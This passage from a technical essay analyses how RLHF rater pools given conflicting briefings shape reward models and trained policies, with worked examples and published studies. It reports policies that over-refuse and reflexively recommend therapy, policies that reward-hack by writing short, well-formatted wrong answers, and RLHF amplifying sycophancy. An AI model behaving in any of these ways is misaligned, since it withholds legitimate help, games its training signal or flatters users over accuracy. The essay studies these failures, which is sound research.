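If a pool often chooses longer responses, its briefing may favour length (a high b), or the longer responses in its pairs may be better (a high qₙ). When two pools judge the same pair, qₙ is the same for both and cancels out, so the difference between their log odds is (b₁ − b₂)xₙ. An ordinary many-facet Rasch model has no such term. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that analysts typically assume a rater is equally severe towards everyone. The Council of Europe guide describes variants that relax this assumption, for example by letting a rater be harsher on one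 gender.

Linking items also let a developer estimate how often two standards conflict. If w is agreement within each pool and a is agreement across pools on the same pairs, the share of pairs on which the standards oppose each other is:

f = (w − a) / (2w − 1)

In the earlier example, this gives (0.905 − 0.662) / 0.81 = 0.30, which is correct. The formula assumes that both pools follow their standards equally often, that raters make independent mistakes and that neither briefing leaves the choice open.

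With 100 linking pairs, each judged once by each pool, the estimate of agreement across pools would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is easily small enough to detect a gap of 24 points. If the standards opposed each other on only 3% of pairs, the gap would be 2.4 points, and the developer would need about 700 linking pairs to make the gap twice the standard error. Choosing pairs on which the briefings seem likely to conflict would require fewer labels, but f would no longer describe the pools' ordinary work.

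Research on examinations offers some guidance on assigning these items. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends having all raters score one common linking set when most work will get only a single rating. *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* (Wind and Jones, 2018) reports simulations in which shrinking the linking set affected estimates of raters more than estimates of examinees or tasks. A linking set that is large enough for grading examinees may therefore be too small for diagnosing raters.

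### Rater drift

Pools that share a standard at the start of a project may not share it a year later. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* reports on 315 practitioners who learned to rate young people's functioning on several scales. Their ratings of behaviour had an average correlation of 0.953 with the reference ratings after training, but only 0.885 a year later. The correlations also varied more between practitioners, with the standard deviation rising from 0.06 to 0.17. At three years the average was back up to 0.945, but only 193 practitioners had usable data.

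The correlation for the total score barely changed over the first year, from 0.990 to 0.989, so anyone monitoring only that figure would have missed the decline in ratings of behaviour. Some other scales improved. The study had no randomised comparison, so it cannot establish what caused these changes. Correlations also would not reveal a uniform change in severity.

Drift in RLHF could also arise because the responses change as the policy learns. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* at first used scores from 1 to 10 and found that raters adjusted their use of the scale as the model's outputs changed. Comparisons avoid that problem, but raters could still come to weigh accuracy, length and tone differently.

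Clinical researchers repeat their checks for this reason. In the *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis*, assessors had to agree with the trial coordinators more than 80% of the time, and the protocol called for a new check every four to six months. Such a check detects a conflict between sites only if everyone is compared with the same reference. In the two-pool example, raters would pass a check against their own trainer's standard, with 95% agreement, but fail one against the other trainer's standard, with only 68%.

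*The impact of Duration of Untreated Psychosis on functioning* describes a closer equivalent of linking items. Raters at two clinics trained on a common set of cases drawn from both clinics' records and repeated the exercise after every 20 new patients at each clinic. A developer could similarly send a few new linking pairs to every pool with each batch of work.

### Separating briefing, people and prompts

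A developer can use linking items to establish that two pools disagree about the same pairs, but not to tell whether the briefings or the raters cause the disagreement. To separate these causes, the developer could randomly assign half of each vendor's raters to each briefing and give everyone the same pairs. This design extends interpenetrated assignment from respondents to briefings.

Suppose Vendor X normally uses a briefing that favours long answers and Vendor Y one that favours short answers. In the experiment, the raters choose the longer response at these rates:

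| | Long-answer briefing | Short-answer briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor X's raters | 80% | 50% |
| Vendor Y's raters | 60% | 30% |

Changing the briefing shifts both vendors' percentages by 30 points, while the vendors differ by 20 points under either briefing. Ordinarily, the developer would see only X's 80% and Y's 30%, and could not tell how much of the 50-point gap came from the briefings.

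In a second round, the developer would move some raters to the other briefing and retrain the rest on their original one. All of them would then judge a new set of shared pairs. Comparing raters with their own earlier choices removes stable differences between people, and the raters who keep their briefing show how much choices change with time and practice alone. The main patterns would have different implications:

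| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Choices follow the briefing, and raters who move change their choices | The briefings cause the conflict |
| Choices differ by vendor under either briefing | The vendors' raters have different values, backgrounds or habits from earlier training |
| The vendors' raters agree on shared pairs under their usual briefings, although their ordinary labels differ | The vendors received different prompts or responses |
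| The briefing affects only one vendor's raters | The other vendor's raters already share the standard, or resist it |
| The briefings differ in the first round, but raters who move keep their old choices | The first briefing has a lasting effect |
| Raters who keep their briefing change as much as those who move | Practice, fatigue or drift explains the change |

Several of these could be true at once. Raters may also have learned their vendor's standard before the experiment, which would make the effect of earlier briefings look like a difference between people. Including newly recruited raters from each vendor would help distinguish the two.

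The Winsteps manual also suggests switching some judges between panels to connect the panels' scores. This works only if the judges keep the same standard when they move, so a developer who moves raters for this purpose should not rebrief them. Testing the briefings requires rebriefing the raters who switch, so the developer then needs shared pairs to connect the pools. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* warns that raters may not change partners as planned, so supervision matters in either case. It recommends analysing the first ratings as soon as they arrive, while there is still time to correct the assignments.

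The design also needs several trainers for each briefing. If one person gives the long-answer briefing and another gives the short-answer briefing, the developer can't tell whether a difference between the groups comes from the written guidelines or from the trainers' examples and answers to questions. Having each trainer give both briefings, to different groups, would separate these effects, provided that trainers don't carry their own preferences from one session into the other.

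## How conflicting reward models shape what the policy does

If nobody finds the conflict between two rater pools, the labels used for training will contain it. Suppose a developer fits one reward model to each pool's labels and combines the two models' scores into a single reward for each response. What the policy learns then depends on those scores, the rule for combining them, and how often the starting model already gave each kind of response.

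### The ideal policy

Training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For an ideal learner, this problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take as their starting point:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β R(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and R is the combined reward. The strength of optimisation, β, is the inverse of the coefficient on the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty means a larger β. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

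For two responses, the formula says that training multiplies the odds of one against the other by exp(β × the gap in their rewards). If three raters in four prefer the first, the gap is ln 3, so its odds triple at β = 1 and grow ninefold at β = 2. From an even start, the policy would give the first response 75% of the time at β = 1, which matches the raters' split, and 90% at β = 2, which exaggerates it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors in combining judgments can look minor in the reward model but grow under strong optimisation.

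### Traits that one briefing favours

Shapira's team derived from this formula a test of whether training makes a behaviour more common. Let g be any measurable feature of a response, such as its length, or 1 if it contains a disclaimer and 0 if not. Their Theorem 1 gives the change in the average of g for a prompt:

average after training − average before = Cov₀(g, exp(βR)) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance across the starting model's responses, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in those responses that have a high exponentiated reward. The paper studies sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, and a single reward model. But the theorem holds wherever the reward comes from, so it also applies to a combined reward and a trait that one briefing favours.

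Suppose 80% of raters in one pool choose the longer answer because of their briefing, which gives longer answers a reward advantage of about 1.4. The other pool's briefing doesn't mention length, and its raters split evenly. If half of the starting model's answers are long and length is unrelated to anything else that affects the reward, adding the two reward models' scores raises the share of long answers to 80% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 2. If the second briefing instead favours short answers just as strongly, the two effects cancel and the share stays at 50%, so a developer who monitored only response length would see nothing unusual.

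Training can also reinforce traits that no briefing mentions. If the starting model's long answers contain more disclaimers than its short ones, rewarding length also makes disclaimers more common.

For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the theorem becomes:

change in the trait's share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of responses that have the trait at the start, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βR) among responses with and without it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the responses have the trait and close to zero when almost all or almost none do. Briefings that conflict over something the starting model rarely does may therefore have little visible effect.

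When optimisation is weak, the change in g is approximately β times the covariance of g with the reward. The covariance with a sum is the sum of the covariances, so each pool affects the behaviour separately and the effects add up. Strong optimisation gives most weight to the highest-scoring responses, so rare responses with extreme scores can reverse the direction of the change.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward back to the labels. Only pairs where just one response has the trait can make the reward favour it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices in those pairs, the effect depends on the average log odds of their choosing the response with the trait. Suppose responses with the trait win 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. They win more than half of the comparisons overall, but the average log odds are about −0.1, so training would slightly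 discourage the trait. A strong prohibition in a briefing can therefore outweigh a mild general preference.

To test the predicted direction, the researchers took questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they sampled more responses, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and less common on the others. This supports the prediction for selection by a single reward model, though selecting responses is simpler than training a policy.

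### A compromise that neither pool prefers

The painkiller question from earlier shows what can happen with two reward models. This time the developer wants both pools to apply the same standard, but pool A's raters were briefed to reward complete answers, while pool B's trainer taught its raters to treat any question about doses as dangerous. A response can answer fully, hedge by describing the risks without giving a figure, or refuse. The scores below are invented, and β is 1.

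| Response | Starting share | A's score | B's score | Trained on A | Trained on B | Trained on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 60% | 2 | −2 | 89% | 4% | 23% |
| Hedged answer | 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 11% | 30% | 69% |
| Refusal | 20% | −2 | 2 | 1% | 66% | 8% |

The summed scores are 0, 2.2 and 0, and their exponentials are 1, 9.03 and 1. Multiplying the starting shares by these exponentials gives 0.6, 1.81 and 0.2. Dividing each product by their total, 2.61, gives the last column.

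The trained model gives the hedged answer most often, although both pools rank it second. Each pool's favourite becomes rarer during training, with full answers falling from 60% to 23% and refusals from 20% to 8%. Someone who saw only the trained model might wrongly conclude that raters prefer hedging.

Suppose the developer now rebriefs pool B to reward complete answers, and its reward model scores the three responses 1, 0.5 and −1. The sums become 3, 1.5 and −3, and the full answer's share rises to 93%. The prompts, starting model and training method are unchanged, so the difference is due entirely to the new briefing.

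Conflict doesn't always produce a compromise. If pool B's scores were the exact opposite of pool A's (−2, −1 and 2), every sum would be zero and training would leave the policy unchanged. The compromise appears only because both pools find the hedged answer tolerable. The hedged answer's share also depends on how hard the developer optimises, and reaches 95% at β = 2. Averaging the scores instead of adding them has the same effect as halving β, and leaves full and hedged answers at 43% each.

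### Consistency as a hidden weight

Adding the rewards from two rater pools gives more weight to the pool whose raters agree more, because more uniform choices produce larger score gaps. If 95% of one pool's raters choose the longer of two answers and 65% of the other pool's choose the shorter, the reward models learn gaps of 2.94 and 0.62 in opposite directions, so the first pool counts nearly five times as much. The sum favours the longer answer by 2.33, so a policy that began with an even split would choose the longer answer 91% of the time at β = 1.

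In the simulations in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling a noise parameter is equivalent to halving every difference in quality, so accuracy on a pair that raters judged correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reaches a similar result by modelling raters' attention. If raters give every comparison the same limited attention, the learned reward is the true reward multiplied by a constant that measures that attention.

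Scaling a single reward model by a positive constant is harmless, since it leaves the ranking unchanged and acts like a change in β. When a developer adds two reward models, the constants become weights, and the model trained on the more uniform rater pool gets more weight. That pool may have had a clearer briefing or more practice, rather than stronger views or better judgment. Frame-of-reference training tends to make raters more uniform, so a vendor that trains its raters thoroughly would gain influence over the policy, whether or not it teaches the standard the developer wanted.

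Briefings can also draw raters' attention to some differences and not others. In Xing's example, response A is best, B is second and C is worst. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B first, because B's large margin over C raises B's score so much. A trainer could cause this by drilling raters on the fault that separates B from C.

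Such choices cannot all come from one set of scores. Xing found similar inconsistencies, larger than sampling noise would explain, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare language models' answers. Uneven attention could explain them, but so could differences in what voters want.

Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the responses are about equally good from pairs that are hard because an important difference is difficult to see. Raters may split evenly on both kinds, and the reward model then learns a small score gap for both, whatever the reason for the split. If one pool's briefing explains how to find a subtle error and the other's doesn't, the reward model trained on the first pool's choices will penalise the error, while the model trained on the second pool's will ignore it. If the two scores are added, the total still penalises the error.

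### One merged reward model or two

Many developers would pool all the labels and fit a single reward model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out what such a model fits, which is the average across raters of the probability that each prefers one response to the other. With two pools, it is:

p = s p₁ + (1 − s) p₂

If two pools of raters contribute equal numbers of labels, and one chooses response A 80% of the time while the other chooses it 20% of the time, the average is 50%. A single reward model trained on both pools' labels then learns no difference in reward between A and the alternative. It would learn the same from two pools that had no preference.

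Separate reward models would also cancel out on this pair if the developer added their scores, but the two methods give different results when one pool is more uniform. In the 95% and 65% example, the longer answer wins 95% of the first pool's comparisons and 35% of the second's. Merging the pools gives a rate of 65% and a gap of 0.62, while the average of the two separate gaps is 1.16, almost twice as large. Merging limits the influence of the more uniform pool because a move from 80% to 95% in that pool changes the average rate only modestly but more than doubles the pool's log odds.

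Merging adds another hidden weight, the number of labels from each pool. If the first pool supplied three quarters of the labels, the merged rate would be 80% and the gap 1.39. A vendor's capacity or price could therefore affect how the policy behaves.

According to Halpern's survey, a merged Bradley-Terry model with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to set each score ranks responses by their Borda score. This is the probability that a random rater prefers the response to a random alternative. The model therefore favours responses that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate.

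In the painkiller example, suppose the pools supply equal numbers of labels and compare every pair equally often. The hedged answer then wins 62% of its comparisons, the full answer 44% and the refusal 43%. The merged model, whose training labels still conflict, also ranks the hedged answer first, but by only about 0.5, compared with 1.1 when the developer averages the two separate models' scores. At β = 1, a policy trained against the merged model would produce 53% full answers, 29% hedged ones and 17% refusals.

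Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, which discards the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues show that this amounts to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Suppose 60% of the raters are in a pool that chooses response A 80% of the time, and the rest are in a pool that chooses it 20% of the time. A gets 56% of the individual votes. With enough raters per pair, A would win almost every majority vote, and the data would no longer reflect the second pool's standard.

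Similar problems arise when raters give scores instead of choosing between responses. *PEBS* (2026) considers raters who use a 0 to 100 scale differently: some spread their scores widely, some bunch them together and some start from a higher baseline. A reward model fitted to all of them describes an average rater who may not resemble any of them. If two rater pools have separate reward models, a developer can check for such a difference by having both models score the same response. With a single merged model, the developer has to return to the original labels and know which pool each came from.

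### How the combining rule treats severity

A pool's severity doesn't affect the policy when the reward models are combined in a weighted sum. If one reward model scores every response to a prompt lower by the same amount, every exponential in the policy formula shrinks by the same factor, and so does Z. Reward models trained on comparisons don't learn a pool's severity anyway, and the zero point of their scores is arbitrary.

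A rule that sets a threshold on a score depends on the score's zero point. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) argues for thresholds because, in a weighted sum, several slightly good scores can hide one that is dangerously low, and training can waste effort on qualities that are already good enough. It proposes making the reward more sensitive below an acceptable level and less sensitive above it. Touvron and colleagues used a threshold on the safety score when they combined Llama 2's two reward models. Constrained training also needs a threshold, since it maximises one reward while keeping another above a minimum.

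Normalising each reward first removes the problem. For each response, the developer subtracts the reward model's average score for that prompt and divides by the standard deviation. The table shows the results of five rules on the original painkiller scores, and again after adding 3 to all of pool B's scores. The averages and standard deviations for normalising come from the starting model's responses.

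| Rule | Full / hedged / refusal | After adding 3 to B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 23% / 69% / 8% | No change |
| Use B's score if it is below zero, otherwise A's | 12% / 83% / 4% | 89% / 11% / 1% |
| Use the lower score | 12% / 83% / 4% | 74% / 25% / 1% |
| Normalise, then add | 44% / 46% / 10% | No change |
| Normalise, then use the lower score | 54% / 40% / 6% | No change |

Adding 3 to pool B's scores doesn't change which responses the pool prefers. Under the threshold rule, though, it turns a policy that mostly hedges into one that nearly always answers in full, because none of B's scores fall below zero any more. Two developers with identical labels could get either result if their reward models had different zero points. The smaller shifts in the last two rows are partly due to normalising, which shrinks these particular scores and so has the same effect as a lower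 β.

Other rules penalise disagreement directly, for example by taking the average of the reward models' scores and subtracting a multiple of their variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that the average, the minimum and this variance penalty are all versions of one pessimistic rule, differing in how far below the average they assume the true reward could be. The rules make sense when several reward models estimate the same quantity and one may be wrong. If the models disagree because their raters were briefed differently, the penalty favours answers that neither pool objects to. In the painkiller example, subtracting half the variance raises the hedged answer's share to 85%.

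### What experiments with several rewards show

Training on several rewards at once is common. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), QwQ's training combined automatic checks of mathematics and code with general reward models, and Kimi k1.5's training also added an explicitly weighted length reward. Recent experiments compare ways of combining such rewards, but most use automatic checks or AI judges instead of reward models trained on ratings from differently briefed groups. They therefore show how the combination methods behave, but not how much conflict inconsistent briefing would cause.

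The usual baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and GRPO adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages each response. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proved that rewards with a larger spread have more influence on the advantage. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. This imbalance is close to the one between the 65% and 95% pools.

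MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, which raises the smaller correlation and lowers the larger one until both are 0.71. Rescaling a reward or shifting it by a constant then doesn't change the ranking of responses, so the method removes both severity and the part of the consistency effect that is the same for every pair. It can't correct a pool whose raters agree about length but disagree about accuracy.

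In one test, Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the GRPO-trained model avoided difficult Japanese by replying in English. Normalising the rewards instead raised readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. An AI judge preferred translations from the model trained with normalised rewards to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the GRPO-trained model's.

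In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA proposed a similar method and tested whether developers can control a policy by changing the reward weights. They trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (units of text roughly the size of a short word). Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely affected how often answers to a set of hard competition problems exceeded the limit. The rate clearly rose only when the weight fell to 0.25. Staying within the limit was much easier than solving the problems, so the model learned to do that first regardless of the weight.

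A developer might try to settle a conflict between rater pools by reducing one pool's weight. If that pool's briefing asks for something easy to produce, such as a short answer or a standard warning, the policy may still adopt it even at half weight.

The NVIDIA team had more success when it gave the length reward only for correct answers. Accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight also had more predictable effects. However, this condition used correctness, which a program can check for mathematics problems. Using a minimum score from a reward model trained on one pool's labels instead would bring back the problem of the arbitrary zero.

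Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case in which an easy reward dominated training. They gave equal weight to correctness, format and length in mathematics. Over five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, because the policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. A developer who watched only the total reward would have thought training was going well. Each reward was reasonable by itself, but fixed weights give a correct, badly formatted answer the same total reward as a wrong, well-formatted one.

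One method for combining rewards keeps raising the weight of whichever ones are low, unstable or no longer improving. With three mathematics rewards, it brought average accuracy on three benchmarks to 61%, compared with 38% for fixed weights and 56% before training. However, those three rewards can all be satisfied at once. When two briefings contradict each other, one reward will always lag, and the method might keep shifting weight between the two rewards.

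An analysis in *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) implies that opposed rewards also affect how GRPO scales differences between responses. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the combined reward, which is smaller when the rewards are negatively correlated because they partly cancel. Suppose two reward models' scores each have a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41, but if their correlation is −0.9, it is only 0.45. Dividing by 0.45 instead of 1.41 makes any remaining difference between responses count about three times as much. When two rater pools disagree about nearly everything, training may therefore amplify the small differences that remain, including noise.

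Hu and colleagues replace the covariances in that calculation with correlations, so that a reward with a large spread no longer dominates the divisor. On a set of programming problems, their largest model solved 24% at the first attempt when trained with this method, compared with 16% with either GRPO or GDPO. The method leaves the sum of the rewards unchanged to keep the developer's chosen weights, so it would also preserve the hidden weight of a more consistent pool of raters.

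Apple researchers Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, studied rules closer to taking the minimum. They trained models on medical questions, with an AI judge checking each answer against 5 to 17 criteria. They compared GDPO's average of the normalised rewards with their minimum and with a soft minimum, which gives more weight to low scores without ignoring the rest. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, the largest model's average scores over five runs were as follows.

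| Rule | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of normalised rewards | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The advantage was less clear for the mid-sized model, where subtracting a variance penalty did about as well as the soft minimum. When the judge's verdicts on one criterion were replaced with random ones, the minimum gave that criterion about 2.1 times its equal share of the weight, and the soft minimum about 1.2 times. A minimum gives the most influence to the lowest reward, even when that reward is wrong, so a pool with a mistaken briefing can veto good responses.

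One drawback of normalising is that it stretches both pools' scores to the same spread, so a pool that sees almost no difference between two responses has as much influence as one that sees a large difference. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* that GDPO still spreads each reward evenly over the whole response, even when the reward concerns only a few words. Their method uses what the automatic check examined to direct each reward to the relevant words. An ordinary reward model gives one number with no such information, so two briefings about different parts of an answer may conflict in training even where the policy could satisfy both.

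### Where training departs from the formula

The policy formula assumes that training reaches the best possible result. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training only approximates this result because data, computing power and model capacity are limited. Yuan's experiment shows that the gap can be large. Answers that were correct, short and well formatted earned the highest reward, so an ideal policy would have favoured them, but the actual policy had stopped producing enough correct answers to learn from. In the painkiller example, refusals might similarly spread further than the formula predicts, because a policy can learn one stock refusal and use it for many prompts, while good hedged answers differ from question to question.

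The formula also takes the reward as given, but reward models have to score responses unlike any that raters judged. Halpern's survey identifies three kinds of generalization: from the judged responses to new ones, from the chosen prompts to new ones, and from the raters to the wider population. A length rule that one rater pool learned for programming questions might carry over to medical advice, where nobody intended it.

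Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, trained a reward model on some categories of harm but not on environmental damage. It gave a high score to a response that explained how to dump toxic chemicals without being caught. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, tested reward models on pairs of similar questions that needed different answers. Reward models built on a 2023 language model matched the right answer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 83% for people. Policies trained with more reliable reward models gave more useful responses.

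Two reward models can agree on every pair that raters labelled and still disagree on the responses the policy learns to write. They can also disagree on labelled pairs but agree on the policy's responses, if neither model learned the rule on which the briefings differed. Comparing their scores on the policy's own responses during training would show whether they disagree there, but not whether the briefings were responsible.

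## What published training projects show

Several developers have described projects in which a model picked up an unwanted habit after training on signals that came from separate groups of people, or that were collected under different instructions or for different tasks. None of these projects varied only the briefing, so each case has competing explanations.

### Choosing the better response or the worse one

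For Anthropic's 2022 assistant, Bai and colleagues collected two sets of labels from raters who chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at every turn. In the helpfulness task, raters asked for help with text-based tasks, such as editing a document, and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as advice on robbing a bank, and chose the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues then treated the other response as the better one in training.

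In both tasks, the chosen response became part of the conversation, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while harmlessness conversations got worse. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness.

The two tasks drew on partly separate rater pools. About 30 selected raters worked regularly, discussed difficult cases with the researchers over Slack and received extra advice on both tasks. A second group, made up of Mechanical Turk workers, worked less regularly and mainly on harmlessness. The two datasets therefore differed somewhat in their raters, instructions and prompts. Anthropic still trained its main assistant with a single reward model based on both datasets.

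The researchers also trained reward models on mixtures of the two datasets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, each with 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one dataset did significantly worse than chance on the other, meaning they tended to prefer the response that raters had rejected. Touvron and colleagues later found the same pattern in SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model from outside Meta. It picked the right response in 67% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but only 34% of its harmlessness pairs.

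The two standards may rarely have conflicted on the same pair, even though they look directly contradictory, because the two tasks used different kinds of prompts. The same person can want a model to explain how to bake a cake and refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A reward model trained only on red-teaming conversations could learn that refusals are good in general, and then reward refusals to harmless requests like the one about baking.

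Reward models trained on both datasets did well on both, which supports this reading. Bai and colleagues think the models may do this by first classifying the request and then scoring the response accordingly. If the two standards had contradicted each other on the same kinds of prompts, no single set of scores could have satisfied both.

Model size also mattered. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest reward model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for their largest, with 52 billion. Larger models were presumably better at telling dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Some of the apparent conflict between two sets of labels may therefore come from a small model's failure to learn when each standard applies.

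Another Anthropic experiment tests whether different raters and instructions are enough to cause interference. The researchers mixed their own labels with OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, which other people had made under other instructions. Large reward models trained on the mixture did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone. Differences between briefings seem to cause little interference when the reward model can easily distinguish the tasks. It would have no such difference in task to rely on if two vendors judged the same kind of everyday question under different rules about length.

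The team also measured how much two reward models diverge when their raters and instructions are the same. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against only one of them. At first the two models gave the policy's responses similar scores. After about 150,000 training samples, the model used for training gave clearly higher scores than the other, because the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were harder to exploit in this way.

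Some disagreement between reward models during training is normal, even when all raters get the same briefing. A developer with two rater pools would therefore need to show that models from different pools diverge sooner or further than two models from the same pool.

### Advice to see a therapist

Early in the Anthropic project, many policies gave exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question. They recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure, which made them much less useful.

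Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a red-teaming prompt, and a policy only has to recognise harmful requests to learn it, whereas helpfulness takes more skill. NVIDIA's model in the previous section similarly learned to stay within a length limit before it learned to solve the problems.

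The design of the harmlessness task made this worse. The researchers would have preferred a policy that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". But raters always continued the conversation with the more harmful response, so beyond the first turn the policy could learn from their labels what to avoid but not what a sophisticated reply would look like.

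Early versions of the experiment had asked for the opposite choice. Raters had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful response. This also caused problems, as it confused some raters and often led to errors in the data. The team planned to collect labels for the best possible response, with clearer instructions about the tension between the two parts of the task.

The therapy habit may have another source, which the researchers don't discuss. The detailed instructions for the helpfulness task told raters that on important or sensitive questions the model should be humble and encourage the user to seek expert advice. One model answer, about introducing a dog to a cat, ended by recommending a vet, breeder or animal trainer if serious problems arose. If raters generalised from this, the helpfulness labels would also have favoured referrals to professionals, and the habit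 would have come from two sets of labels that agreed.

But raters did not always follow these instructions. The same document warned them to be very suspicious of web links because the model often invented them, yet raters often preferred responses with links that didn't work. The researchers partly solved the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This also counts somewhat against this explanation, because the change would have been less likely to work if the helpfulness labels had strongly favoured referrals.

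That remedy changed which questions the policy practised on, so at least part of the habit came from the balance of prompts. The case is good evidence that the design of a rating task can shape a policy's behaviour in ways its designers didn't foresee, but it is weak evidence about inconsistent briefings, because Anthropic wanted the two tasks to teach different things.

### What a mixed reward model retains

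Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked inside reward models trained on the same Anthropic data. They trained each of six small language models on the helpfulness labels, on the harmlessness labels and on both, using three random seeds each time, which produced 54 reward models. They then used 17 tests of helpfulness and 8 of harmlessness, in which a reward model has to give the best of two or more responses the highest score.

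To measure what joint training loses, they defined retention:

retention = items that the mixed model and at least one single-aim model got right / items that at least one single-aim model got right

Average retention was 0.57 on the helpfulness tests and 0.62 on the harmlessness tests. Mixing the labels destroyed much less than 40% of what the single-aim models had learned, however. These figures overstate the loss because the single-aim models get some items right by luck, and the measure counts these as items the mixed model should have retained. On a test with two responses per item, a mixed model that guessed at random would have a retention of 0.50. More generally, if the mixed model's successes were unrelated to those of the single-aim models, its retention would equal its ordinary accuracy.

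The mixed models' accuracy averaged 50% on the helpfulness tests and 61% on the harmlessness tests, not far below their retention. The single-aim models' accuracy provides a more direct comparison. In averages calculated from Tanwar and Atanasova's results for each test, the helpfulness-only models scored 51% on the helpfulness tests and the harmlessness-only models scored 71% on the harmlessness tests. Mixing therefore lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on helpfulness and about 10 points on harmlessness.

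Even this 10-point loss is partly misleading, because most of the harmlessness tests reward refusals. XSTest is more balanced because it pairs unsafe requests, which a model should refuse, with safe requests that only sound dangerous, which it should answer. The reward models' accuracy was as follows:

| Labels used for training | Requests to refuse | Requests to answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
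| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

Each single-aim model learned little more than to favour refusals or to favour answers, and did barely better than chance across both kinds of request. The mixed models were less accurate on each kind than the better single-aim model, but much more accurate overall. This again suggests that the two sets of labels reflected standards for different situations, and that a reward model needed both sets to tell the situations apart.

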